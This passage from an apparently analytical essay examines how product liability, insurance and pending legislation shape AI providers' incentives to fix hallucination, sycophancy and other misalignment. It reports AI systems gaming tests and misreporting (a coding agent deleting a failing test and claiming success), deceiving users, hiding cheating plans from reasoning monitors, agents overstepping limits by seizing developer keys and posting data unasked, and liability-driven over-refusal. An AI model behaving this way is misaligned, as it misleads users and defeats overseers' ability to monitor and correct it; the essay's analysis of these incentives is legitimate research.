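If buyers knew how dangerous each product was, they would pay less for the dangerous ones, and companies would invest in safety even without liability. Spence also considered buyers who underestimate the danger. They pay too little for safety, and liability corrects this by making the producer pay for the failures that buyers overlooked. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, added that a strictly liable company has to include the cost of the harm in its price, so people buy less of a dangerous product. Under negligence law, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so its price doesn't include them.

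Thirty years later, Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubted that the benefits of liability were worth the cost for many widely sold products. Customers hear about dangerous products and stop buying them, and regulators can ban them. If these pressures already produce a safe design, lawsuits mainly add expense. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that for every dollar that reaches a victim, who often has insurance anyway, a dollar or more goes to lawyers and administration. They found little evidence in research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that liability had made these products safer.

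Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this evidence was too thin to support such a broad conclusion. They also argued that people whom a company has wronged are entitled to redress, even if the process is expensive.

For chatbots, the argument that market pressure makes product liability unnecessary is most convincing for mistakes that users notice. Lawyers, for example, will stop using a chatbot that keeps inventing court cases. The argument is much weaker for sycophancy, which market pressure can make worse, because some users enjoy flattery and may leave a provider that stops it. It is also weaker for harm to people who don't use the chatbot, since they have no subscription to cancel.

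Regulation does not fill the gap yet. The aircraft, cars and vaccines in the research all had established federal safety regulators. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Trump administration in effect already requires approval before companies release advanced models, and three serious bills would write federal oversight into law. Congress has passed none of them, and they mainly address dangerous capabilities, not flattery or wrong tax answers.

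### A provider's sums

Suppose a chatbot causes $100 million of harm a year, and an alignment fix that costs $20 million a year would cut this to $40 million. The fix prevents $60 million of harm, so society gains $40 million a year after paying for it. If the provider pays for a share *s* of the harm, the fix saves it $60 million × *s*. A provider that cares only about liability therefore buys the fix only if *s* is more than one third.

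Suppose $60 million of the harm is purely financial, the other $40 million is injury and property damage, and the fix reduces both in the same proportion. The sizes of the reductions in the table are invented, because nobody has measured them, but each reduction comes from a real rule.

| | Provider's yearly bill without the fix | What the fix saves it | Is it worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
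| Every victim recovers in full | $100 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Tort law excludes financial losses, and disclaimers remove most warranty claims for them (−$50 million) | $50 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Some losses are too small to sue over or too hard to prove (−$15 million) | $35 million | $21 million | Barely |
| Arbitration and class-action bans deter more claims (−$10 million) | $25 million | $15 million | No |

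The provider's average share is now 25%, but it varies widely by kind of harm. Suppose $2 million of the remaining bill goes to people who lost money and $23 million to people with injuries or damaged property. The provider then pays about 3 cents for each dollar of financial loss and 58 cents for each dollar of other harm. A $10 million project would save it only $1 million if it prevented $30 million of financial losses, but about $17 million if it prevented $30 million of injuries. American law therefore gives providers a fair reason to work on sycophancy and very little reason to work on ordinary hallucination.

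Legal costs or added revenue can make the fix worthwhile again. If the provider spends 40 cents on its own lawyers for each dollar it pays out, its bill returns to $35 million. Or the fix might bring in more than $5 million a year from customers who value reliability. If it brought in more than $20 million, the provider would buy it without any liability, and lawsuits over the remaining harm would only add legal costs, which is Polinsky and Shavell's argument in simplified form.

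The one-third threshold also assumes that the provider keeps paying for the harm that remains after the fix, which most design defect claims would not require. If a court accepts that the improved chatbot is reasonably safe, the provider owes nothing for the remaining $40 million. If the provider leaves out the fix, every victim can argue that it would more likely than not have prevented her loss, because it prevents 60% of losses. The fix then saves the provider its whole $25 million bill and is worth buying. Under this rule, the fix is worthwhile once the provider would otherwise have to pay for a fifth of the harm.

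The same rule can also give providers no incentive at all. If the fix would have prevented only 40% of the harm, a victim with only statistical evidence could not show that it would probably have prevented her injury, and the provider might owe nothing. Plaintiffs also have to find out that the fix exists.

### Which kinds of misalignment have a price?

Liability depends on harm rather than on a model's tendencies, so a provider whose model is prone to deceiving users pays nothing in court until someone suffers a loss.

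| Kind of misalignment | Law most likely to make the provider pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | European, British and Australian consumer law; US consumer protection statutes; product liability if someone is injured | US disclaimers and caps; most losses are purely financial |
| Sycophancy | Product liability, negligence and rules on unfair practices | Proving that it caused an illness |
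| Cheating on tasks | Contract law | The customer may never notice |
| Deceiving the user | Consumer protection statutes | Few deceptions come to light |
| Harm to third parties | Negligence and product liability | The EU directive excludes companies; US courts disagree about what a product is |
| Catastrophe | Negligence and product liability, in theory | The harm exceeds what any company can pay |

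Providers face almost no legal consequences when their models cheat at a task. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing, then reports that everything works. The fault may surface months later as a bug that nobody traces back to the agent. The customer is also likely to be a business, which usually has less legal protection than a consumer. Published tests of how often models cheat probably put more pressure on providers than the courts do, because a business can choose another model.

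Deception fits consumer protection statutes better. If a chatbot falsely tells a user that it has checked a source, it misleads her about the service she is paying for, whether or not the company meant it to. But most users never find out. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, calculated how much a court should add to a company's damages when the company escapes liability for some of the harm it causes. If the company pays in only one case out of ten, total damages have to be ten times the loss. Colorado's triple damages would be enough only if at least a third of the deceptions led to successful claims.

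### Strangers and the SAFE AI Act

Three members of Congress, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, want developers to pay more when their models harm third parties. They released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, Hashim and colleagues report. Jacobs' office had earlier published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), in which she promoted the act's civil penalties and its emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

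This provision could help the stranger whose computer system the chatbot damaged. A federal rule on agents' actions might spare him the argument over whether the chatbot is a product. It would not help the subscriber, because she is a customer, not a third party. In the worked example, suppose $15 million of the harm falls on strangers and the provider would otherwise pay for a third of it. Full liability to strangers would raise its bill by $10 million, to $35 million, which is just enough to justify the fix even under the one-third rule.

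Much would depend on how courts interpret the word "unintended". If an agent breaks into a system during an ordinary errand, neither the user nor the developer intended the break-in. But if a criminal tells an agent to break in, only the user intended it, and a court would have to decide whose intention counts. Maloy is the draft's only Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

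Representative Lori Trahan released a separate draft in October, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act would leave stronger state laws in place, so states could go further. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model state law that would ban forced arbitration and liability waivers, allow class actions and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. These provisions would remove several of the reductions in the table. But the model law imposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm, so it would not change what providers pay for everyday mistakes.

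### More harm than a company can pay for

A company that causes more harm than it can pay for has too little reason to be careful, as Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Anthropic is a useful example because it had to disclose its finances and risks before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's money on hand at $131 billion.

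Suppose a company that can pay at most $131 billion in damages has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is only $1.31 billion. A safety measure that cost $2 billion a year and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year. It would reduce the company's expected payment by only about $660 million a year, so liability alone would not give the company a financial reason to buy it.

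Shareholders would lose the company's whole value, not just its cash, which makes them more careful than the calculation suggests. But Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers could compete with victims for whatever was left. The law also couldn't hold a company liable for human extinction, since no one would be left to sue it.

Insurance usually helps reduce smaller risks, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents can demand precautions and charge careful customers less. But Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus it filed on October 26 that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If no insurer will cover that harm,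 none has a financial stake in how carefully the company tries to prevent it.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing cover risks. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second kind of prospectus. The omission is not surprising, since a prospectus exists to inform investors.

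Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty would allow its directors to buy the $2 billion safety measure but would not force them to, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it. Anthropic also warns that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. Liability for every developer would reduce that disadvantage, because rivals that skipped the tests would take on more legal risk.

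Courts could also make companies pay for near misses. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argues that developers should face consequences for limited harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using punitive damages for this. Suppose an escaped agent does $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. A company with $131 billion could not have paid the other $869 billion, so the court would add a thousandth of that shortfall, $869 million, to the damages while the company can still pay.

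However, the one-in-1,000 chance would be little more than a guess. The award would also be about 87 times the actual damage, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) favors regulation where companies cannot pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and liability where they know more about their risks than regulators do. AI developers cannot pay for a catastrophe, but they know their models better than regulators do. The SAFE AI Act draft addresses both problems by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment.

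### Could liability make chatbots worse?

A provider can reduce its legal costs without improving its model, and the cheapest way is to add another warning. Under the commentary to section 402A, a seller who gives an adequate warning may assume that people will follow it. Under the newer Restatement, however, a warning is no substitute for removing a danger that the company could reasonably have designed out of its product. The EU directive's recitals take a similar position, so adding warnings works best against warranty and deception claims.

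A chatbot that refuses to answer can do more damage than one that adds warnings. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 tax questions, 990 of them correctly. If each correct answer is worth $10 to the user and each wrong one costs the user $500, users gain $9,900 and lose $5,000, which leaves them $4,900 better off overall. But at two cents an answer, the provider earns only $20. If it had to pay the $5,000, it would stop answering tax questions, and users would lose that net benefit.

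This example shows that strict liability may lead developers to withdraw a product that does more good than harm, because they pay for the harm but do not collect all the benefits. A common defense of strict liability, which the Institute for Law & AI's commentary offers in reply to worries about innovation, is that it merely makes developers pay for the harm they cause, but this leaves out the benefits they do not collect. Rather than withdraw the product, the provider could charge more than $5 for each tax answer and compensate the users it misleads. Users would still come out ahead on average, but free users would lose access. In Europe, a chatbot that refused too many ordinary questions might also fall below the quality that consumers can expect. Refusals are a good reason to be cautious about liability for financial errors, but a weaker one for sycophancy, since a chatbot loses little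 of value when it stops praising a delusion.

Providers may also narrow the stated purpose of their chatbots, for example by calling them writing tools and prohibiting medical questions. That could defeat some warranty claims, although the Bronco II case suggests that a company cannot encourage a use in its marketing and then say the product wasn't meant for it. In tort, foreseeable use matters more than the stated purpose. Changing the terms alone does not make users safer, but they may be safer if the provider actually stops its chatbot from answering medical questions and leaves them to a separate, better-tested product.

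A provider might conclude that it is safer not to measure sycophancy, because internal tests can become a plaintiff's best evidence. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a case about a Ford Pinto that burst into flames after a rear-end collision, Ford's own crash tests helped prove that the company had known about the danger. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages.

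Ignorance is a poor defense, though. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and required them to test their products. Shavell (1992) also showed that a strictly liable company has good reason to investigate its risks, because it pays for the harm whether or not it knew about them. Good records can also help the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US government agency NTIA, notes that developers facing a lawsuit can benefit from information about which practices are defensible.

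These replies are convincing for a company that acts on its test results. A company that finds a problem and ignores it may still be worse off in court than if it had never tested. Legislators could remove this advantage of not testing by making missing tests count against a company. A separate model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) includes rigorous testing before release among the factors that decide whether an AI model is defective. In recommendations to Congress, the Institute for Law & AI proposes a duty to test for emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear in a model without anyone planning them.

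Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give AI developers a conditional shield from liability in return for disclosing information about their models' training and specifications (VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025)). This would encourage disclosure, but wherever the shield applied, it would also remove the financial incentive that liability creates to prevent harm.

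A company might also fear that fixing a fault will be taken as an admission that the product was defective. Many courts exclude evidence of later repairs for this reason, but California allows it in strict liability cases. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a defect in place and risk many more lawsuits just to keep evidence of the repair out of one trial.

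The most worrying possibility is that providers will train away only the behavior that plaintiffs can see. A plaintiff's evidence is usually her chat history, so a provider could remove the flattery and leave a model that still agrees with everything she believes. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) reports a similar result with cheating. When a model was penalized for revealing plans to cheat on programming tasks in its written reasoning, it learned to hide the plans and kept cheating.

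Plaintiffs can see more than the chat history, because courts can order a provider to disclose its internal tests and an expert can replay the conversations. Making flattery subtler also doesn't protect the provider if users still fall ill and can prove why. But both points assume that someone notices the harm. A model that hides its cheating and deception better leads to fewer lawsuits, so liability alone may reward training that makes such behavior harder to detect. Outside testers could counter this by looking for hidden cheating directly, provided that a failed test has consequences for the company even when no customer has complained.

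## What have providers and insurers done in response to liability?

Providers changed their conduct after people began to sue, as we would expect if liability gives them a reason to align their models. But these changes may have had other causes, such as press coverage, a new law, a planned release or a safety incident. Many also affected who may use a chatbot rather than how the model behaves, and only changes in behavior bear directly on alignment.

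| Date | Change | What it affected | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI gives teenagers a separate, more cautious model | Behavior toward minors | A new lawsuit by two Texas families that week |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | Access and settings | The Raine lawsuit; FTC orders |
| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains ChatGPT for conversations about delusions and self-harm | Behavior | The Raine lawsuit; months of press coverage |
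| November 2025 | Character.AI bars minors from open-ended chats | Access | The *Garcia* order; FTC orders; a California law; a bill in Congress |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages | Access and settings | The California law takes effect |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Choice of model | Lawsuits over GPT-4o; newer models |
| May 2026 | OpenAI trains ChatGPT to notice danger that builds up over time | Behavior | The Tumbler Ridge shooting and lawsuits over it |
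| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Development | Incidents involving its agents |

### Changes to how ChatGPT responds

OpenAI's October 2025 update is the best-documented change in behavior. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving advice. In one published example, a user says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and the updated chatbot tells him that no aircraft or outside force can do that. The subscriber needed a reply like this when she described hidden messages from strangers.

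OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways. For the automated tests, the percentages below are reductions in the failure rate, calculated from the pass rates OpenAI published. For example, the pass rate for psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 92%, so the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%.

| Fall in unwanted replies | Automated tests, against GPT-5 of August 2025 | Estimate for real conversations, against the same model | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
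|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most informative, because the automated tests use the same definitions of a good reply that OpenAI used to train the model. By those ratings, the new model would still give between 48 and 61 unwanted replies for every 100 from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI chose unusually difficult conversations and cautions in an addendum to GPT-5's safety report that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

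The Raine family's lawsuit, filed on August 26, 2025, probably explains part of this work. A week later, OpenAI announced parental controls and said it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025).

The lawsuits explain the improvement on delusions less well. The first suits by users who say ChatGPT made them delusional appear to date from November 2025, a month after the update. Newspapers had been describing such cases since early summer. OpenAI's lawyers may have expected lawsuits, but bad publicity was already enough reason to act. The company had also withdrawn its most flattering update four months before the Raine suit, because users complained.

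Lawsuits can't be fully separated from publicity, though, because they produce much of it. The Raine complaint quoted Adam's conversations at length, and newspapers around the world repeated the quotes. A lawsuit can therefore put pressure on a provider years before any court orders it to pay.

In May 2026 OpenAI addressed danger that becomes apparent only gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in tests about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in tests about harming others. Across separate conversations, the gains were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% safe replies to 30%, or from 60% to 90%.

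The October update had not covered harm to others. OpenAI added that coverage three months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and about two weeks after the victims' families sued. Two weeks is very little time to consult forensic psychologists, train a model and run thousands of tests, so the shooting is a more likely cause than the lawsuits. OpenAI says it has worked with mental health experts for more than two years, which would mean that work began before the *Garcia* suit.

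OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5, almost three weeks before the Raine suit. Users who missed the older model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Lawsuits may have made OpenAI more willing to retire GPT-4o, but companies also routinely replace old models. The model's return in August 2025 is better evidence that customers can push a provider toward a riskier model, as economic theory suggests.

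### Limits on who may use a chatbot

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors took effect on November 25, 2025. The ban may protect teenagers who would otherwise have used the app, but it only changed access and did not make the model safer for vulnerable adults. It may have been partly a response to Megan Garcia's lawsuit, which had been moving toward trial since May, but the company cited press reports and questions from regulators. California had passed a law on companion chatbots two weeks before the company announced the ban, and the day before the announcement, two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors.

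OpenAI's software estimates from account information and patterns of use whether someone is under 18, and if so applies stricter settings that change both access and the chatbot's behavior. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes one such setting, which makes the chatbot more cautious about graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and sexual or violent roleplay. Adults get the ordinary responses unless they turn the setting on.

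These limits are cheaper than retraining a model and easier to explain to a judge. They also closely address the lawsuits, whose best-known plaintiffs are parents, but they do nothing for adult subscribers.

### The training pause and Florida's motion

OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September 2026, before Florida filed its motion, so the pause was not a response to that filing. *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Florida filed on Monday, September 28, and that a spokesman said that day that OpenAI had announced the pause on Friday. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), mentions the pause with the phrase "after Florida's filing," which refers to when the spokesman made his statement.

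On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. Hours later, it announced that it was pausing training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one incident, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without instructions to do so. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

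It was the company's second pause in three months. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also shifted resources toward safety. Both pauses came soon after an incident or its disclosure. OpenAI also canceled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on the day of Florida's motion, but Wheatley attributes this to concerns researchers raised during internal testing.

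OpenAI resumed training on October 1, six days after announcing the pause, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It did so despite the threat of an injunction, as Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. When it resumed, OpenAI had tightened its security and cut off internet access during the training of its most advanced models. These measures improve control over a model rather than its alignment, because they make it harder for the model to reach outside systems without reducing its tendency to try.

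Liability may still have been a factor, because Florida had been suing since June. KSL also reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Each organization could be in the same position as the stranger with the damaged computer system. A company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would have had less reason to tell them, unless the law required disclosure or the company expected them to find out anyway.

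### Insurers exclude generative AI

Businesses usually buy commercial general liability insurance to cover injuries they cause to other people and damage to other people's property. Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (Lerner, 2026) reports that three optional exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026.

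Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or finished work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI broad enough to include any chatbot. A toymaker whose policy contained the broadest exclusion could have no cover for a child's injury if the chatbot in its doll told the child to do something dangerous.

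The insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. It applies to almost any use of AI and to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

Of the subscriber's three losses, the ISO exclusions matter most for the hospital treatment, if a court would otherwise have treated a delusion as a bodily injury. Even without the exclusions, a general liability policy would not have covered the missed tax credit, because it was a purely financial loss. The policy would not normally have covered the stranger's lost files either, because the standard wording does not count electronic data as property.

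Nobody knew in July how many insurers had adopted the exclusions, but *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, says the broadest one is starting to appear on policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer, told Insurance Journal that she expects the exclusions to spread quickly. She also thinks some insurers will instead charge extra to cover AI risks, because customers who use AI every day may not want a policy that excludes it.

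The exclusions do not seem to be a response to large payouts for chatbot injuries. A Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal found that AI lawsuits increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but McMullin says most AI litigation so far has concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and misleading statements to investors. Insurers set prices from past claims, and they have hardly any for chatbot injuries.

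The effect on safety depends on who loses insurance cover for AI. Older policies often covered AI by default because they did not mention it, so a careless company might pay the same premium as a careful one. Without that cover, a large provider has to pay for harm out of its own funds and has more reason to prevent it. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model may go bankrupt instead. Its best protection is to choose a safer model or ask the model's provider to share the risk, which puts some pressure on providers.

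### Insurance for AI that underperforms

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI, although the law firm Fenwick notes that exclusions are more common. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, started offering cover for chatbot errors through the Lloyd's of London insurance market in 2025. Armilla tests a system first, and the policy can pay if the system's performance later falls. In the company's example, a chatbot's share of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%.

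Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month and each wrong answer costs the shop $5. Errors would cost $2,500 a month at 95% accuracy and $7,500 at 85%. If the policy covered the full difference, the insurer would pay $5,000 and the shop would bear the remaining $2,500.

This comes close to a promise to pay if a chatbot's accuracy falls below a stated rate, which warranty law has not led providers to make. It works because the shop's chatbot answers a limited range of questions that an insurer can test in advance. A general-purpose chatbot has no such limit, and its accuracy may be much lower for one user than for another. This kind of policy also rewards consistency more than quality, since a chatbot that was right only 70% of the time when Armilla tested it, and still is, has not underperformed.

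### Why do providers guarantee copyright but not accuracy?

Providers do accept one large risk for their business customers, the risk of being sued for copyright infringement over AI output. Between September 2023 and January 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised certain paying businesses an indemnity, meaning they would defend the customer against such claims and pay any resulting damages or settlements. The conditions vary, but a customer generally loses the protection if it deliberately tries to copy protected work or switches off the provider's filters. Ordinary consumer subscriptions do not usually include the indemnity.

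The same companies disclaim the output's accuracy. One reason is that a customer can do little about copyright risk. The customer does not know what the model was trained on and cannot compare every paragraph with every published book, whereas the provider chose the training data and can filter the output. Under Priest's theory of warranties, the provider should bear this risk. A customer can check facts more easily, at least in its own field.

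Copyright claims are also much rarer than wrong answers, and even a small error rate can become expensive when people ask many questions. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers, and each year one in 2,000 faces a copyright claim that costs $1 million. The provider pays for five claims, or $500 per customer. Suppose also that each customer asks a million questions a year, 0.5% of the answers are wrong, and one wrong answer in 100 causes a $1,000 loss. Each customer then has 50 losses totaling $50,000, a hundred times the copyright cost.

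A copyright dispute also ends clearly, with a court ruling or a settlement, whereas under an accuracy guarantee it is hard to prove cheaply that an answer was wrong.

The main objection to this explanation is that if a court ruled that a model's ordinary output infringed copyright, every customer could need help at once. But such a ruling would threaten the provider's business with or without the indemnity. Providers were also already defending themselves against copyright owners, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books. Promising to defend customers as well adds relatively little to litigation that a provider cannot avoid, and it reassures corporate lawyers who might otherwise block a sale.

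The indemnities show that providers will guarantee their output when large customers insist and the cost is predictable. Individual subscribers do not have similar power to bargain over accuracy.

### Did liability make other products safer?

Chatbot lawsuits are too recent to show the long-term effects of liability, so the best evidence comes from other industries. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Higher liability costs were associated with more product innovation at low to moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. Liability raised research and development spending, relative to company size, by an estimated 15% for the average company in the sample.

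This study compares different companies at about the same time, so it cannot fully rule out that innovative companies attract more lawsuits. A later study of changes in state law reached a similar conclusion. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports that states that limited doctors' malpractice liability had 14% fewer medical device patents. The drop was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery, probably because doctors there had less reason to buy devices that prevent mistakes.

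Chatbot providers seem to face liability at the low end of the range Viscusi and Moore studied, since no jury appears to have ordered one to pay for an injury. If their finding carries over, somewhat more liability would encourage research. It gives no reason to expect the same of claims large enough to bankrupt a developer.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) follows 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020, a period with 37 mass litigations and more than 215,000 individual cases. While a company was defending a mass litigation, it became about 40% less likely to seek approval for new products of the same type. Its other product lines did not slow down, and the affected ones recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were linked to fewer deaths and injuries than earlier ones.

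To check whether the lawsuits caused the slowdown, the study used a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that shielded the most strictly reviewed devices from many state claims. Lawsuits over those devices fell, and the results supported the main finding. This is the most encouraging evidence for using liability to improve safety, but the timing fits AI badly because the litigation lasted about seven years on average, longer than ChatGPT had existed as of December 2026.

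Liability did more damage when it reached suppliers. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer. Other suppliers then stopped selling materials for implants of all kinds. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents for other implants fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices, and put the cost of the lost devices at at least $4.1 billion a year. DuPont's own innovation did not suffer, because implants were a small part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no role in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered after four or five years.

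They suggest the same thing could happen in AI, where small companies depend on large suppliers. A provider that feared lawsuits over a therapy app could refuse to supply its model to any mental health company, including careful ones. The *Garcia* ruling on Google as a component maker makes that fear reasonable. But DuPont sold a plain material and did not help design the jaw implant, while a model's provider shapes what the app tells its users. Exempting model providers as Congress exempted DuPont would remove liability from the company best able to fix sycophancy.

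The best-known legal limit on lawsuits covers small aircraft. Before 1994, people could sue a manufacturer over a plane built decades earlier, and Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes because of liability. The General Aviation Revitalization Act then barred most claims against manufacturers once a plane with fewer than 20 seats was 18 years old. Cessna's chief lawyer estimated in 1997 that new lawsuits had fallen by more than half. Both companies soon resumed production, so liability had probably kept some useful products off the market.

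*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the same law to study safety. When a plane turns 18, its owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer, but the manufacturer can do little to change the plane's design, so any change in accidents at that point should come from the people who fly and maintain it. A later version of the study found that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013). Modest reductions in flying explained much of the fall. Owners without the right to sue also flew less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans.

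The study held manufacturers' precautions constant and measured only those of owners and pilots, so its result does not show that liability makes products more dangerous, although people sometimes cite it as proof of that. The result does lend some support to disclaimers for losses like the missed tax credit, since a user who knows that nobody will compensate her may check the answer or decide not to ask, but it does not support disclaimers for the delusion or the damage to the stranger's system.
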